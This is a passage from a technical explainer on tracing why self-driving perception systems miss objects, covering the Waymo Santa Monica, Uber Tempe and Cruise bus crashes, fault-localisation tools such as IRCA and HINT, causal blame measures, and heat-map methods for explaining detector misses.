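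The occlusion labels are also unreliable. Lazar and colleagues trained a network to assign them, and the best version recognised 92% of the signs that were at least partly hidden but also marked about a quarter of the fully visible signs as hidden. If any labelled occlusion excused a miss, the score would leave out many misses of fully visible signs. The network did worst at the 75% level, where it gave the same label to only 36% of the signs that human annotators had placed there. Lazar and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators' choices at this level were subjective.

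The network labels a patch of the image that it cuts out around a tracked sign. If the detector missed the sign completely, which is when a label is most needed, there is no box to show where to cut, so a person or another program has to find the sign first.

The percentage of a sign that is hidden can't settle whether it could have been seen. A driver would probably recognise a stop sign with its lower half behind a hedge, because much of the octagon still shows. A narrow pole across the middle hides less of the sign but more of the word. A fairer test would be to show the same images to people who don't know where the sign is. If they can find it, the miss was a limitation of the software, even if most of the sign was hidden. The developer benefits when more misses are classed as unavoidable, so someone outside the team that built the detector should set the boundary between avoidable and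 unavoidable misses before seeing the results.

### The child behind the Suburban

Sometimes the object was out of sight. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that determines the causes of transport accidents, published a preliminary account in March.

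According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing for a stop sign in the lane opposite the Waymo taxi. A girl got out of the fifth vehicle through its right rear door, on the side away from the taxi. She went around the front of the vehicle and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban, which was between her and the approaching taxi.

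Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the software detected the child as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car braked hard from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. If that is right, the perception system didn't miss her. We still need to explain why the car was going about 17 mph past a row of vehicles that could hide a child.

NHTSA opened an investigation, announced in its *ODI Resume* (2026), into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the time of day and the young pedestrians around. It also planned to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools, including whether they keep to posted speed limits.

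The accounts differ about what hid the girl. NHTSA describes a double-parked SUV, and Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) attributes the same description to Waymo. But Waymo's crash report, in the copy published as Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13850* (2026), mentions only vehicles stopped in the opposing lane, which fits the queue the NTSB describes. The NTSB's account is probably more accurate because it had video from a school camera and from the car. Waymo could more easily have anticipated a queue than a double-parked car, since cars are likely to line up at the stop sign beside a school on any school morning, and children are likely to get out of them.

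The speed limit doesn't settle whether 17 mph was appropriate. The collision happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argued that the car was probably going faster than 15 mph while still in the slower zone. That may be true, but the published figures don't prove it. Braking hard from 17 to 6 mph takes about 12 feet, so the car probably started braking about 28 feet past the end of the slower zone. It could have left that zone at 15 mph and reached 17 mph in that distance with gentle acceleration. The car's log should show how fast it was going when it left the zone.

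### Waymo's comparison with a human driver

Waymo added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. It gave no method or data for this estimate. The taxi's impact speed also comes from Waymo and isn't in the NTSB's account.

If the taxi and the human's car both brake at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.6 metres and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.3 metres. The claim therefore implies that the human starts braking 2.3 metres later than the taxi, a delay of 0.3 seconds at 17 mph. Software could plausibly react that much faster than an attentive person.

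The comparison's weakness is the starting speed. Waymo's statement doesn't name its model, but slides by Victor (2021) describe NIEON, which predicts the response time of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. If Waymo used this model or something like it, the modeled driver reacts very well once the girl appears but starts at the same 17 mph as the taxi. A real driver who had noticed the school and the queue might have been going more slowly.

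If the human driver needs 0.7 seconds to start braking, the shortest human reaction time that Shetty and colleagues consider, Waymo's figures imply that the girl came into view when the car was 6.6 metres from the point of impact. If the same driver had approached at 14 mph instead of 17, the car would have hit her at about 6 mph, roughly the same speed as the taxi did. At 12 mph, it would have stopped before reaching her. These numbers depend on the assumed reaction time and braking, but under these assumptions, driving 3 mph slower reduces the impact speed about as much as the software's quicker reaction does.

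The girl came from the taxi's left and was struck near its right headlight, so she had almost crossed in front of it. If the taxi had arrived a few tenths of a second later, it might have missed her.

Shetty and colleagues give a general condition for how slowly a car should go past things that could hide a person. The car can stop in time if v² ≤ 2a(d − vρ), where v is its speed, a its braking deceleration, d the distance at which the hazard appears and ρ the reaction time. They apply it to a driver who suddenly sees a car turning across the road 12 metres ahead. With a reaction time of 0.7 seconds and moderate braking of 4 metres per second squared, that driver can stop in time only from about 17 mph or less.

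If a child might step out just 2 metres ahead, a car that reacts in 0.4 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared could go no faster than about 7 mph and still stop in time. Nobody would accept driving that slowly past every parked car in a city. Shetty and colleagues argue that planning for the worst case everywhere would slow traffic too much to be practical, and they want vehicles and roadside equipment to share what they detect instead. Without such a network, a reasonable speed has to depend on how likely somebody is to step out. That likelihood is unusually high outside a school at drop-off time, which is a good reason to drive slower there than the posted limit requires.

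To judge the taxi's speed, investigators need to know what Waymo designed it to do near a school. NHTSA asked how the company identifies school zones and determines their speed limits, but the answer appears blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters story from 9 November 2026, mentions the Santa Monica investigation but doesn't report an outcome.

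## Finding the stage at which the object was lost

When a car fails to respond to an object that was in plain view for long enough, engineers look for the stage of the software that lost it. If the car saved the output of every stage, they can follow the object from one stage to the next.

### Comparing each stage with the street

Engineers first establish what was in the street at each moment, usually by having people label the saved camera and lidar data. They compare each stage's output with those labels, in the order the stages run, until they find the first output that doesn't match. Then, in the simplest form of counterfactual replay, they replace that output with the correct one and rerun the later stages to see whether the car would have stopped.

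Suppose a taxi runs a stop sign. Its log contains a high-scoring box around the sign and a steady track of it from 60 metres away, but the rule that matches signs to lanes assigned the sign to a side street, so the planner never received it. The engineers change the rule's output to "applies to this lane" and rerun the planner, and this time the taxi stops at the line.

That rerun shows that the planner works with the right input, but it doesn't locate the fault by itself, because a correct stop line would have made the taxi stop no matter which earlier stage had failed. The engineers also have to check how the suspect stage handles correct input. Here the lane rule received a correct track and still produced the wrong output, so the fault is in the rule.

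The first mismatch between a stage's output and the street may not matter, because no stage's output matches the street perfectly. A detector might draw every box slightly too wide without affecting the driving. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*, warn against simply blaming the first program that behaves abnormally. Their diagnostic tool, HINT, also checks whether the abnormal output was passed down from an earlier fault, compensated for one, or was unrelated to the failure.

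They give an example from Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. A car stayed behind a nearly stationary vehicle that it had room to overtake. It had detected the vehicle, but a faulty filter in the prediction software removed the correct forecasts of the vehicle's movement and left one in which the vehicle would get in the car's way. Staying behind was reasonable given that forecast. An engineer who looked only at the car's behaviour would probably have checked the planner first.

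### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car operated by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an employee in the driver's seat had the job of supervising it. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows that the car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, and that the software tracked her until the crash. This rules out the explanation, sometimes given, that the car failed to detect her.

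The table shows how the software labelled her and where it expected her to go. The car was in the right-hand lane, and she was crossing from its left.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
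| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its recent positions and a goal that depended on its label. It normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It gave an object labelled "other" no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. Because the label kept changing, the software kept ignoring positions that would have shown something moving sideways towards the car's lane.

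Keeping the history might not have been enough to predict that she would cross. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds the label had been stable long enough to give the software some history, but it still predicted that she would travel along the next lane, because that was the goal it gave to vehicles and bicycles. A "pedestrian" label might have helped. The software gave pedestrians away from a crosswalk no explicit goal, but it could predict that they would cross if it labelled them as pedestrians continuously and measured their speed. It never labelled her as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that didn't consider jaywalking. That explains the missing path better than it explains the changing labels, which came from the part of the software that classified objects.

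At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software mistook the pedestrian for a stationary object and planned to steer right around her. She was walking to the right, and 0.3 seconds later that plan no longer worked. The software then recognised an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking.

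The car gave the operator no alert when the delay began. She had been looking down towards her phone for most of the previous five seconds. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software sounded an alert. It planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had designed it not to brake hard unless that would prevent the collision altogether. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

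We can estimate from the recorded speeds how much each fault mattered. At 2.5 seconds the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact and needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's braking limits, so a correct prediction then would have been just early enough. At 1.2 seconds the car was about 22 metres away. If it had started braking then without the delay, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, because under Uber's limit the brakes took 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted force. Uber later raised that limit to 20 metres per second cubed. With the higher limit and no delay, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. The delay made the crash worse, but most of the time available had already passed by the time the system made the correct prediction.

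The car began slowing slightly before the software recognised the emergency because its planned route included a right turn. An investigator reading the log could easily mistake this for a first reaction to the woman.

Darkness did not hide her either, although she appears in the car's forward video only about two seconds before impact. According to the NTSB, the road looked considerably brighter to investigators who visited at the same hour than it does in the video. In a police test, an officer driving the car could see a similarly dressed colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

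### What two reruns of the crash could show

Volvo and Uber each simulated the crash with different software in control. Volvo tested the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own software was driving. The companies had worried that the two systems' radars would interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. In the simulation, Volvo's system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact. It avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

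In the 17 successful cases, the car slowed enough for the woman to walk clear. This result depends on Volvo's assumption that she would have kept walking in a straight line at a constant speed. In the real crash she looked towards the car about a second before impact. If she had noticed it braking hard, she might have hurried across or stopped in front of it. Any rerun in which the car behaves differently has this problem, because the log only records how other road users reacted to what the car actually did.

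Volvo also assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the simulation couldn't test whether Volvo's own system would have recognised a person pushing a bicycle at night. The system's pedestrian braking was designed for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed when the simulated braking began.

Uber reran the crash with its software from September 2018. The newer version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross and braked in time. By then Uber had changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, to allow for people crossing away from crosswalks, and to brake in emergencies without the one-second delay. The rerun is decent evidence that the new version would have prevented the crash, but it can't show which of the old faults caused the crash, since Uber changed several things at once.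 To find out, Uber would have had to change one thing at a time in the March software.

Differences in timing can also make a rerun differ from the original drive. The programs in a driving system run side by side and exchange messages, and a laboratory computer may deliver those messages in a slightly different order from the car's computer. If a bounding box reaches the tracker too late, the tracker may drop an object that it kept tracking during the drive. Zheng and colleagues ran each of their test cases at least three times because the outcome could vary.

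Engineers should first rerun the event several times with nothing changed, to measure how often the original software misses the sign. Suppose it misses the sign in seven of ten reruns. If the taxi then stops in a single rerun with a corrected detector, that proves little, because it would have stopped three times in ten anyway. Three stops in a row would be more convincing, since the original software would manage that less than 3% of the time.

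A recording also becomes less useful once the simulated car moves differently from the real one. If the simulated car brakes at 4 metres per second squared where the real car held its speed, after two seconds it is 8 metres behind its recorded position, and the saved images show the street from the wrong place. Engineers can use the original recording to test whether a new detector finds the sign. To test whether the car then stops safely, they usually need a simulator to generate new sensor data. A detector may behave differently on generated images than on real ones.

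### How long to remember an object

In Tempe the software discarded an object's history while the object stayed in view. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) studies what happens when the object itself briefly disappears from the perception system's output. The study simulated a car following another on a highway and removed the vehicle ahead from that output, imitating the effect of attacks in which someone places an object on the road to confuse the lidar.

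When the perception system lost the vehicle for more than 0.4 seconds, the following car crashed in 27.3% of runs. It never crashed in this scenario when perception worked normally. The collisions happened after the vehicle reappeared, because the braking software treated it as newly detected. Braking started 0.6 seconds late on average, and a car doing 65 mph covers 17 metres in that time. A tracker works out speed from successive positions, so a new track gives it less data for estimating the closing speed, which the emergency brake needs to calculate how soon a collision will happen.

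The exact percentage depends on the simulated controllers, which were deliberately simple. The published figures for normal driving are also not quite consistent. Emergency braking was supposed to begin when a collision was 1.2 seconds away. It began in 6.1% of runs, but the shortest time to collision in any run was 1.6 seconds. The general result is still plausible because it follows from how the tracker and the brake work.

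Ganiuly and colleagues also tested phantom obstacles, the problem that had led Uber to delay its braking. Phantoms triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of the highway runs, so Uber had reason to worry. But in 72.6% of those cases the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds, so a wait much shorter than Uber's one second would have filtered out most of the false alarms in that simulation. Even a short wait, though, also delays the response to a real vehicle that the system loses and then detects again.

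Software can also rely too long on something its sensors no longer detect. On 23 March 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless taxi run by Cruise hit the back of an articulated city bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible connection. Cruise called the collision a fender-bender and said nobody was hurt, according to KSAT's *GM Cruise recalls 300 robotaxis after crash involving bus* (2023).

The taxi had detected the bus. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software perceived both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop in front of the taxi. The rear section then hid the front one, and the bus slowed down. Although the sensors could still see the rear section slowing, the software predicted that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the taxi braked too late.

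Cruise classified this as a prediction problem, but its description leaves some doubt about the stage. The tracker may have kept the hidden section moving at its old speed, or the prediction software may have given too little weight to the slowing of the visible section. An engineer with the log could find out which happened by comparing the tracker's speed for the rear section with that section's true speed. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), Cruise marked the cause of the defect as not reported.

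The faulty code had been running in cars on the road for ten weeks. Cruise updated all 300 affected cars two days after the collision and finished its investigation four days after that. The company stated that the same scenario would not recur with the new software, but neither document describes the tests behind that statement.

### Causal analysis of sensor fusion

The search is harder when the car combines data from several sensors, because an object may disappear from the lidar branch and the camera branch for different reasons. *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, which Wang, Zhou and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, describes a method called IRCA that automates the search for such systems.

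IRCA starts with a causal graph, a diagram without loops in which each program is a point and arrows lead to the programs that receive its output. It compares each program's output with the true objects and records missing objects, phantom objects, wrong labels, and wrong positions, sizes or speeds. Many of these faults result only from bad input, so IRCA then replaces a program's output with the correct one, reruns the perception system and checks whether the failure disappears.

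IRCA begins where branches merge and corrects the branch with the fewest programs behind it. If the merged output becomes correct, IRCA keeps that branch as a cause and sets the others aside. If the output is still wrong despite the correct input, IRCA marks the merging program as faulty and continues with the other branches.

Within a branch, IRCA divides the chain of programs in half. It corrects every program in the first half, and if the failure remains, the second half must contain a fault. The first half needs its own check either way, because the correction may have hidden a fault there. By repeating this on smaller and smaller groups, IRCA can find several faults without testing every program separately.

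To keep reruns comparable, Wang and colleagues sent the replacement messages at the original rate, synchronised the simulator with the driving software, and checked that they could reproduce each failure. They tested the method on seven groups of faults that developers had reported in Autoware, all involving missed objects such as lorries, cyclists and traffic cones.

IRCA had an F1 score of 95.4%. F1 is high only if a method names most of the true causes and few false ones. Three earlier methods scored 75.0%, 67.2% and 47.2%. IRCA needed about three interventions and less than five minutes per failure. When the researchers inserted several faults at once, its score fell to 88.6%, still well ahead of the others.

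The team also drove a real car with a lidar and a camera around a small community. The car missed a pedestrian standing 13 metres ahead, very close to a stationary Nissan. Its perception system ran two lidar programs in parallel. One was a neural network, and the other grouped nearby laser points into objects. IRCA identified the grouping program as a cause, and when the team corrected that program's output, the pedestrian appeared in the car's description of the street.

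Developers reported a similar failure in which the neural network missed a cyclist whose laser points overlapped with a car's, and the grouping program merged the cyclist and the car into one object. Correcting either branch would have prevented the failure.

IRCA gets full credit in its headline score for finding one complete set of faults whose repair would restore the object. When Wang and colleagues required it to find the faults in every branch, its score on the camera and lidar system fell from 97.5% to 78.3%. An engineer who fixes only the branch that IRCA identifies will see the cyclist reappear, but the other branch will still be broken, so the car will lack the protection that a second branch should provide.

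The method also depends on the graph being complete. One Autoware car got stuck in front of a ramp that it treated as an obstacle, although its object-recognition programs were working correctly. The team eventually found that the planner was also receiving raw lidar points that bypassed those programs. IRCA could rule out object recognition, but it couldn't find a connection that was missing from its graph.

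More basically, IRCA requires the correct output of each program. A simulator can supply it automatically, but after a real incident someone has to reconstruct it from recordings. IRCA also works only where each branch produces its own list of objects. The Qualcomm design described earlier merges lidar data into the camera image before drawing any boxes, so it offers fewer places to intervene.

Finally, Wang and colleagues assume that each fault along a causal path would cause the failure by itself, so the failure remains until all of them are repaired. They acknowledge that faults that are harmless alone could cause a failure together, but say they found no such case. That is true only within a single path. The two lidar branches that both lost the cyclist are such a combination, since either branch would have prevented the miss if it had worked properly.

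### Diagnosis without a rerun

Some newer tools try to avoid reruns altogether. HINT, from Zheng and colleagues, works from the recording of a failure, the system's design documents and its source code. It converts the recording into a timeline and a map of the scene, and language models propose faults and check them against the record. Once it has identified a suspect program, it compares what the code does with the requirements in the design documents.

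HINT identified the right program for eight of nine real Apollo bugs (88.9%), but for only a third without the map and the description of the scene. Zheng and colleagues also tested 63 faults they inserted themselves. All their test faults were in prediction, planning or control, so the results don't show how well HINT would diagnose a missed stop sign. They also left out failures that appeared more than five seconds after the fault, which is shorter than the 5.6 seconds between the first wrong label and the impact in Tempe.

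*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (November 2026) describes a similar approach for automated heavy vehicles. It too uses only the incident recording, because rebuilding a scenario for a rerun takes work and may not be possible. Such a tool can't change a suspected cause and observe the result, so it can produce an explanation that fits everything in the recording and is still wrong. An engineer should therefore treat its answer as a hypothesis to test when a rerun is possible.

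*A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) notes that leading causal tools search for the single most likely cause, although different faults can produce the same outcome. For example, if a car fails to stop for another vehicle, perception may have missed the vehicle, the control software may have failed to apply the brakes, or both.

### When two faults share the blame

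Suppose a self-driving taxi runs a stop sign that its camera missed and its map didn't contain. Either source would have been enough to make the taxi stop, so repairing just the camera software or just the map would have prevented the event. A fault is usually considered a cause if the event wouldn't have happened without it, which makes each of these faults fully to blame.

Now suppose the taxi is designed to work without a map entry for the sign. The camera missed the sign, and the planner had a bug that would have made it ignore the sign even if the camera had detected it. The taxi would still drive through if engineers repaired only the camera, because of the planner's bug, or only the planner, because it would receive no detection. By the same test, neither fault is to blame, even though they were the only two faults.

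Wang and colleagues found real examples of both situations. The case in which two parallel lidar branches lost a cyclist resembles that of the camera and the map. In Apollo, the car missed two pedestrians because its camera detector failed and the fusion program ignored the output of earlier programs. The pedestrians appeared only when the team corrected both faults.

One way to divide responsibility is to use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing a group's earnings among its members. To apply them to faults, imagine starting with a working car and adding the faults one at a time, in every possible order. A fault scores 1 in an order if adding it turns a safe run into a failure, and 0 if it makes no difference. Its Shapley value is its average score over all the orders. For a fault i among n faults, the formula is:

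φ(i) = sum over S of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

S stands for each possible set of the other faults, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of faults in it. The value v(S) is 1 if those faults together cause the failure and 0 if they don't. With two faults, there are two orders, and each counts for half:

- **Camera and map:** the camera fault scores 0 if it comes first, because the map still works, and 1 if it comes second. Its value is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½.
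- **Camera and planner:** the camera fault scores 1 if it comes first, because it is enough to cause the failure, and 0 if it comes second. Its value is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

The other fault also gets one half in each case. Shapley values always add up to the whole failure, which makes them useful for dividing a bill between two suppliers. But an engineer who sees only these two values can't tell whether one repair would be enough or both are necessary.

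In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026), Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues distinguish between what is enough to reproduce a failure and what has to change to avoid it. They studied simulated cars that crashed on tracks with up to 19 obstacles. In their main example, the car crashed into obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were enough to reproduce the crash, and so were obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 didn't prevent the crash, because obstacle 1 could take its place, but removing both did.

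They call a minimal set of this kind, whose removal changes the outcome, a necessary explanation. An item's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it. Their items were obstacles, but the definition also works for software faults if "removing" a fault means repairing it.

| | Camera and map both had to fail | Camera or planner fault was enough |
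|---|---|---|
| Does repairing one fault prevent the event? | Yes, either one | No |
| Shapley value of each fault | ½ | ½ |
| Degree of responsibility of each fault | 1 | ½ |

The difference matters more when there are three faults. Suppose the camera and the map both fail, and the planner also has a bug that would cause the event by itself. The planner's Shapley value is ⅔, and the camera and the map get ⅙ each. Repairing only the planner would not have prevented the event on that trip, because the camera and map failures together would still have caused it, though an engineer might conclude from the Shapley values that this repair would solve most of the problem. The smallest repair that would have prevented the event is the planner plus either the camera or the map, and all three faults have a degree of responsibility of ½.

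Finding these sets takes many reruns. For one group of tracks with 15 obstacles, Yaacov and colleagues' method needed an average of 161 simulations, compared with 442 for trying every set in order of size. A driving system with a few suspect programs is much easier to search, since five faults have only 31 possible combinations.

When either of two repairs would have been enough on its own, none of these measures shows which would prevent more failures in future. That depends on how often the faults occur and whether they occur together. If the camera misses one sign in 100 and the map independently lacks one in 1,000, both fail at one sign in 100,000. But if the map was made with the same recognition software, both could fail at up to one sign in 1,000. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) models a related problem, with two sensors whose miss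 rates depend on conditions such as occlusion and distance.

The Tempe crash resembles the case of the camera and the map more than the case of the camera and the planner, because several safeguards had to fail. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least reduce the impact. If the companies' simulations are right, either Volvo's emergency braking or Uber's later software would probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB nevertheless named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. That ranking depends on what the operator and Uber were each supposed to do, so the simulations can't justify it.

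## Asking why the network missed it: heat maps and other explanations after the fact

The NTSB could explain much of the Tempe crash from rules that Uber's engineers had written, such as the one that discarded an object's history when its label changed. A neural network has no such rules to read, only millions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. So when the detector is the stage that failed, engineers need another way to find out why.

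Most available methods produce post-hoc explanations, in which a separate method explains the network's output afterwards. The best known is the heat map, which marks the parts of an image estimated to have influenced the output. But when the detector misses a sign, there is no detection for a heat map to explain, so it helps to find out first at which stage of processing the detector lost the sign.

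### Where inside the detector the sign was lost

Many detectors propose candidate boxes, adjust their edges, score them for each type of object and delete duplicates. In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) used the true box of a missed object to check which of these steps lost it. They tested two detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. With a confidence threshold of 0.3, Faster R-CNN missed 29% of the objects and RetinaNet missed 33%. The table breaks down these misses.

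| What happened to the missed object | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate box covered it well enough | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| The detector moved a good box off it | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Every well-placed box scored too low for any object type | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| A well-placed box scored as the wrong type | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| The duplicate clean-up deleted a correct box | 7.1% | 6.6% |

The scores cause most of the misses, even some that look like errors in placing the boxes. When the nearest reported box was badly placed, the detector had usually also produced a well-placed one but discarded it because its score was too low.

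These shares depend on the setting. In images from robots exploring underground, low scores accounted for 83% to 95% of misses. In images of household objects held at odd angles, most misses happened because the detector confused the object with another type. A driverless-taxi company would therefore have to run the procedure on its own misses. The procedure doesn't cover transformer-based detectors such as the DETR family, so the company would need a different one for those.

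The "scored too low" row combines cases that need different explanations. A sign that scores 0.29 against a threshold of 0.30 was almost detected, and the engineer wants to know what kept its score just below the threshold. A sign that scores 0.01 may be of a kind the network never learned to recognise. If the clean-up deleted a correct box, the engineer may not need a heat map, because the lists of boxes before and after that step show which box displaced it.

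### Maps from gradients

An image network converts a picture into a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each one has high values, or activations, where a certain pattern appears, such as a red edge or a leafy texture. Grad-CAM, a method from 2017, combines these grids into a heat map. It gives each feature map a weight and then adds the maps together:

α(k) = (1 ÷ Z) × sum over all positions (i, j) of ∂y/∂A(k, i, j)

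heat(i, j) = max(0, sum over k of α(k) × A(k, i, j))

Here y is the score to be explained, A(k, i, j) is the activation of feature map k at position (i, j), and Z is the number of positions. The gradient ∂y/∂A is the rate at which the score changes with that activation. A feature map's weight is positive if the map tends to raise the score and negative if it tends to lower it.

Suppose the red-edge map has a weight of 0.3 and the leaf map a weight of −0.1. Where leaves overlap the sign, the activations are 2 and 3, so the heat is 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Over the tree next to it, the activations are 0 and 3, so the sum is −0.3, which the formula raises to zero. The tree lowered the score, but on the heat map it looks the same as empty sky. This can hide the cause the engineer is looking for when explaining a miss, though it matters little when explaining a detection.

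Grad-CAM is fast, but it requires access to the network's internals and was designed for classifiers, which label a whole picture. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues applied it to the detector YOLOv3 in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) and found that it highlighted every object of a similar type rather than only the one they had asked about. If the network detected only one of two stop signs at a junction, an engineer could mistake evidence about the detected sign for evidence about the missed one.

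### Maps from masking, worked by hand

Petsiuk and colleagues' own method, D-RISE, needs only the detector's inputs and outputs. It hides random parts of the image, reruns the detector and records how well the target survives. The idea comes from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, who used it on classifiers. For a detector, the location of the box matters as well as its label, so D-RISE compares the target box t with each box j that the detector produces:

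s(t, j) = IoU(t, j) × cos(P(t), P(j)) × O(j)

IoU is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. The cosine measures how similar their class scores are. O is the detector's score for whether box j contains any object at all, and D-RISE leaves it out for detectors that don't produce one. The weight w(i) of mask i is the highest s among all the boxes found under that mask. The heat map H is the weighted sum of the masks M, which are 1 where the image is visible and 0 where it is hidden:

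H = w(1) × M(1) + w(2) × M(2) + … + w(N) × M(N)

An example image has four parts: the top of a stop sign, the bottom of the sign, its pole and a tree. Under mask 2 in the table below, the best box has an overlap of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.9 and an object score of 0.7, so its weight is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.50. These numbers and the other weights in the table are invented.

| Mask | Visible parts | Weight |
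|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top and bottom of the sign | 0.60 |
| 2 | Top of the sign, pole | 0.50 |
| 3 | Bottom of the sign, tree | 0.10 |
| 4 | Pole, tree | 0.00 |

The top of the sign is visible under masks 1 and 2, so its total is 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10. The bottom's total is 0.70, the pole's is 0.50 and the tree's is 0.10. Each part is visible under two masks, so dividing its total by two gives its average weight when visible: 0.55 for the top, 0.35 for the bottom, 0.25 for the pole and 0.05 for the tree.

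The average score over all four masks is 0.30. With enough random masks, a part that has no influence ends up at the overall average. Parts that score higher help the detection and parts that score lower hinder it, so the pole looks almost irrelevant and the tree seems to lower the score.

But the tree's low value may be an accident, because no mask showed the tree together with the top of the sign. If a fifth mask showed both and had a weight of 0.50, the tree's average would rise from 0.05 to 0.20. This is why Petsiuk and colleagues used 5,000 masks for most of their maps. That took about 70 seconds per image with YOLOv3 and nearly three minutes with Faster R-CNN, which is acceptable in an investigation but far too slow for a moving car.

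Other methods directly mark the regions that hurt a detection. *BSED* (2023) scores each region's positive or negative contribution to a detection using Shapley values, the method described earlier for dividing responsibility among faults.

### Choosing a target when there is no box

To explain a miss, the engineer has to choose a box for the method to explain. The choice determines which question the map answers.

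| Target | Question the map answers |
|---|---|
| The true box, drawn by a person | Does anything in the image make the detector more likely to report a sign here? |
| A discarded candidate near the sign | What gave this candidate the score it had? |
| The nearest reported box | Why did the detector report this instead? |

The true box is always available, even if the detector never proposed a candidate. Petsiuk and colleagues used it to make a heat map for a backpack that a detector had missed, and the map highlighted the straps. They suggest that in such cases the network recognised useful features and probably failed afterwards, for example while removing duplicate detections. A blank map would suggest that the network had never learned the features.

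The clean-up is unlikely to have caused this miss, since low scores caused at least eight times as many misses as the clean-up did in Miller and colleagues' figures. The straps may have been too little evidence. A map made with the true box may also mix the reasons for several candidates, because D-RISE takes the best-matching box under each mask, and that can be a different candidate each time.

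A candidate that the network discarded for its low score gives a more specific answer. It is an output that gradient methods can start from, although Petsiuk and colleagues argue that these methods can't explain misses because there is no such output. *DExT* (2022) computed gradient maps from candidates close to missed objects. The candidate for one missed motorcycle had scored 0.13 against a threshold of 0.5, and the map marked the fuel tank and the right throttle. The map explains where the 0.13 came from but not why the score didn't reach 0.5, which is what the engineer needs to know.

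The nearest reported box is the best target for a heat map when the detector mistook the sign for something else, or when a badly placed box displaced a correct one. To explain a wrong label, Petsiuk and colleagues made one map for that label and one for the correct label, then subtracted one from the other. For a television labelled as a microwave, the difference highlighted the surroundings.

The engineer can make a similar comparison for the taxi from the first section, where the sign's score flickered between 0.45 and 0.55, by making heat maps for the same candidate in two neighbouring images, one scored below the threshold and one above it. Because the street and the network are almost identical in both, a difference between the maps is a better clue than either map alone.

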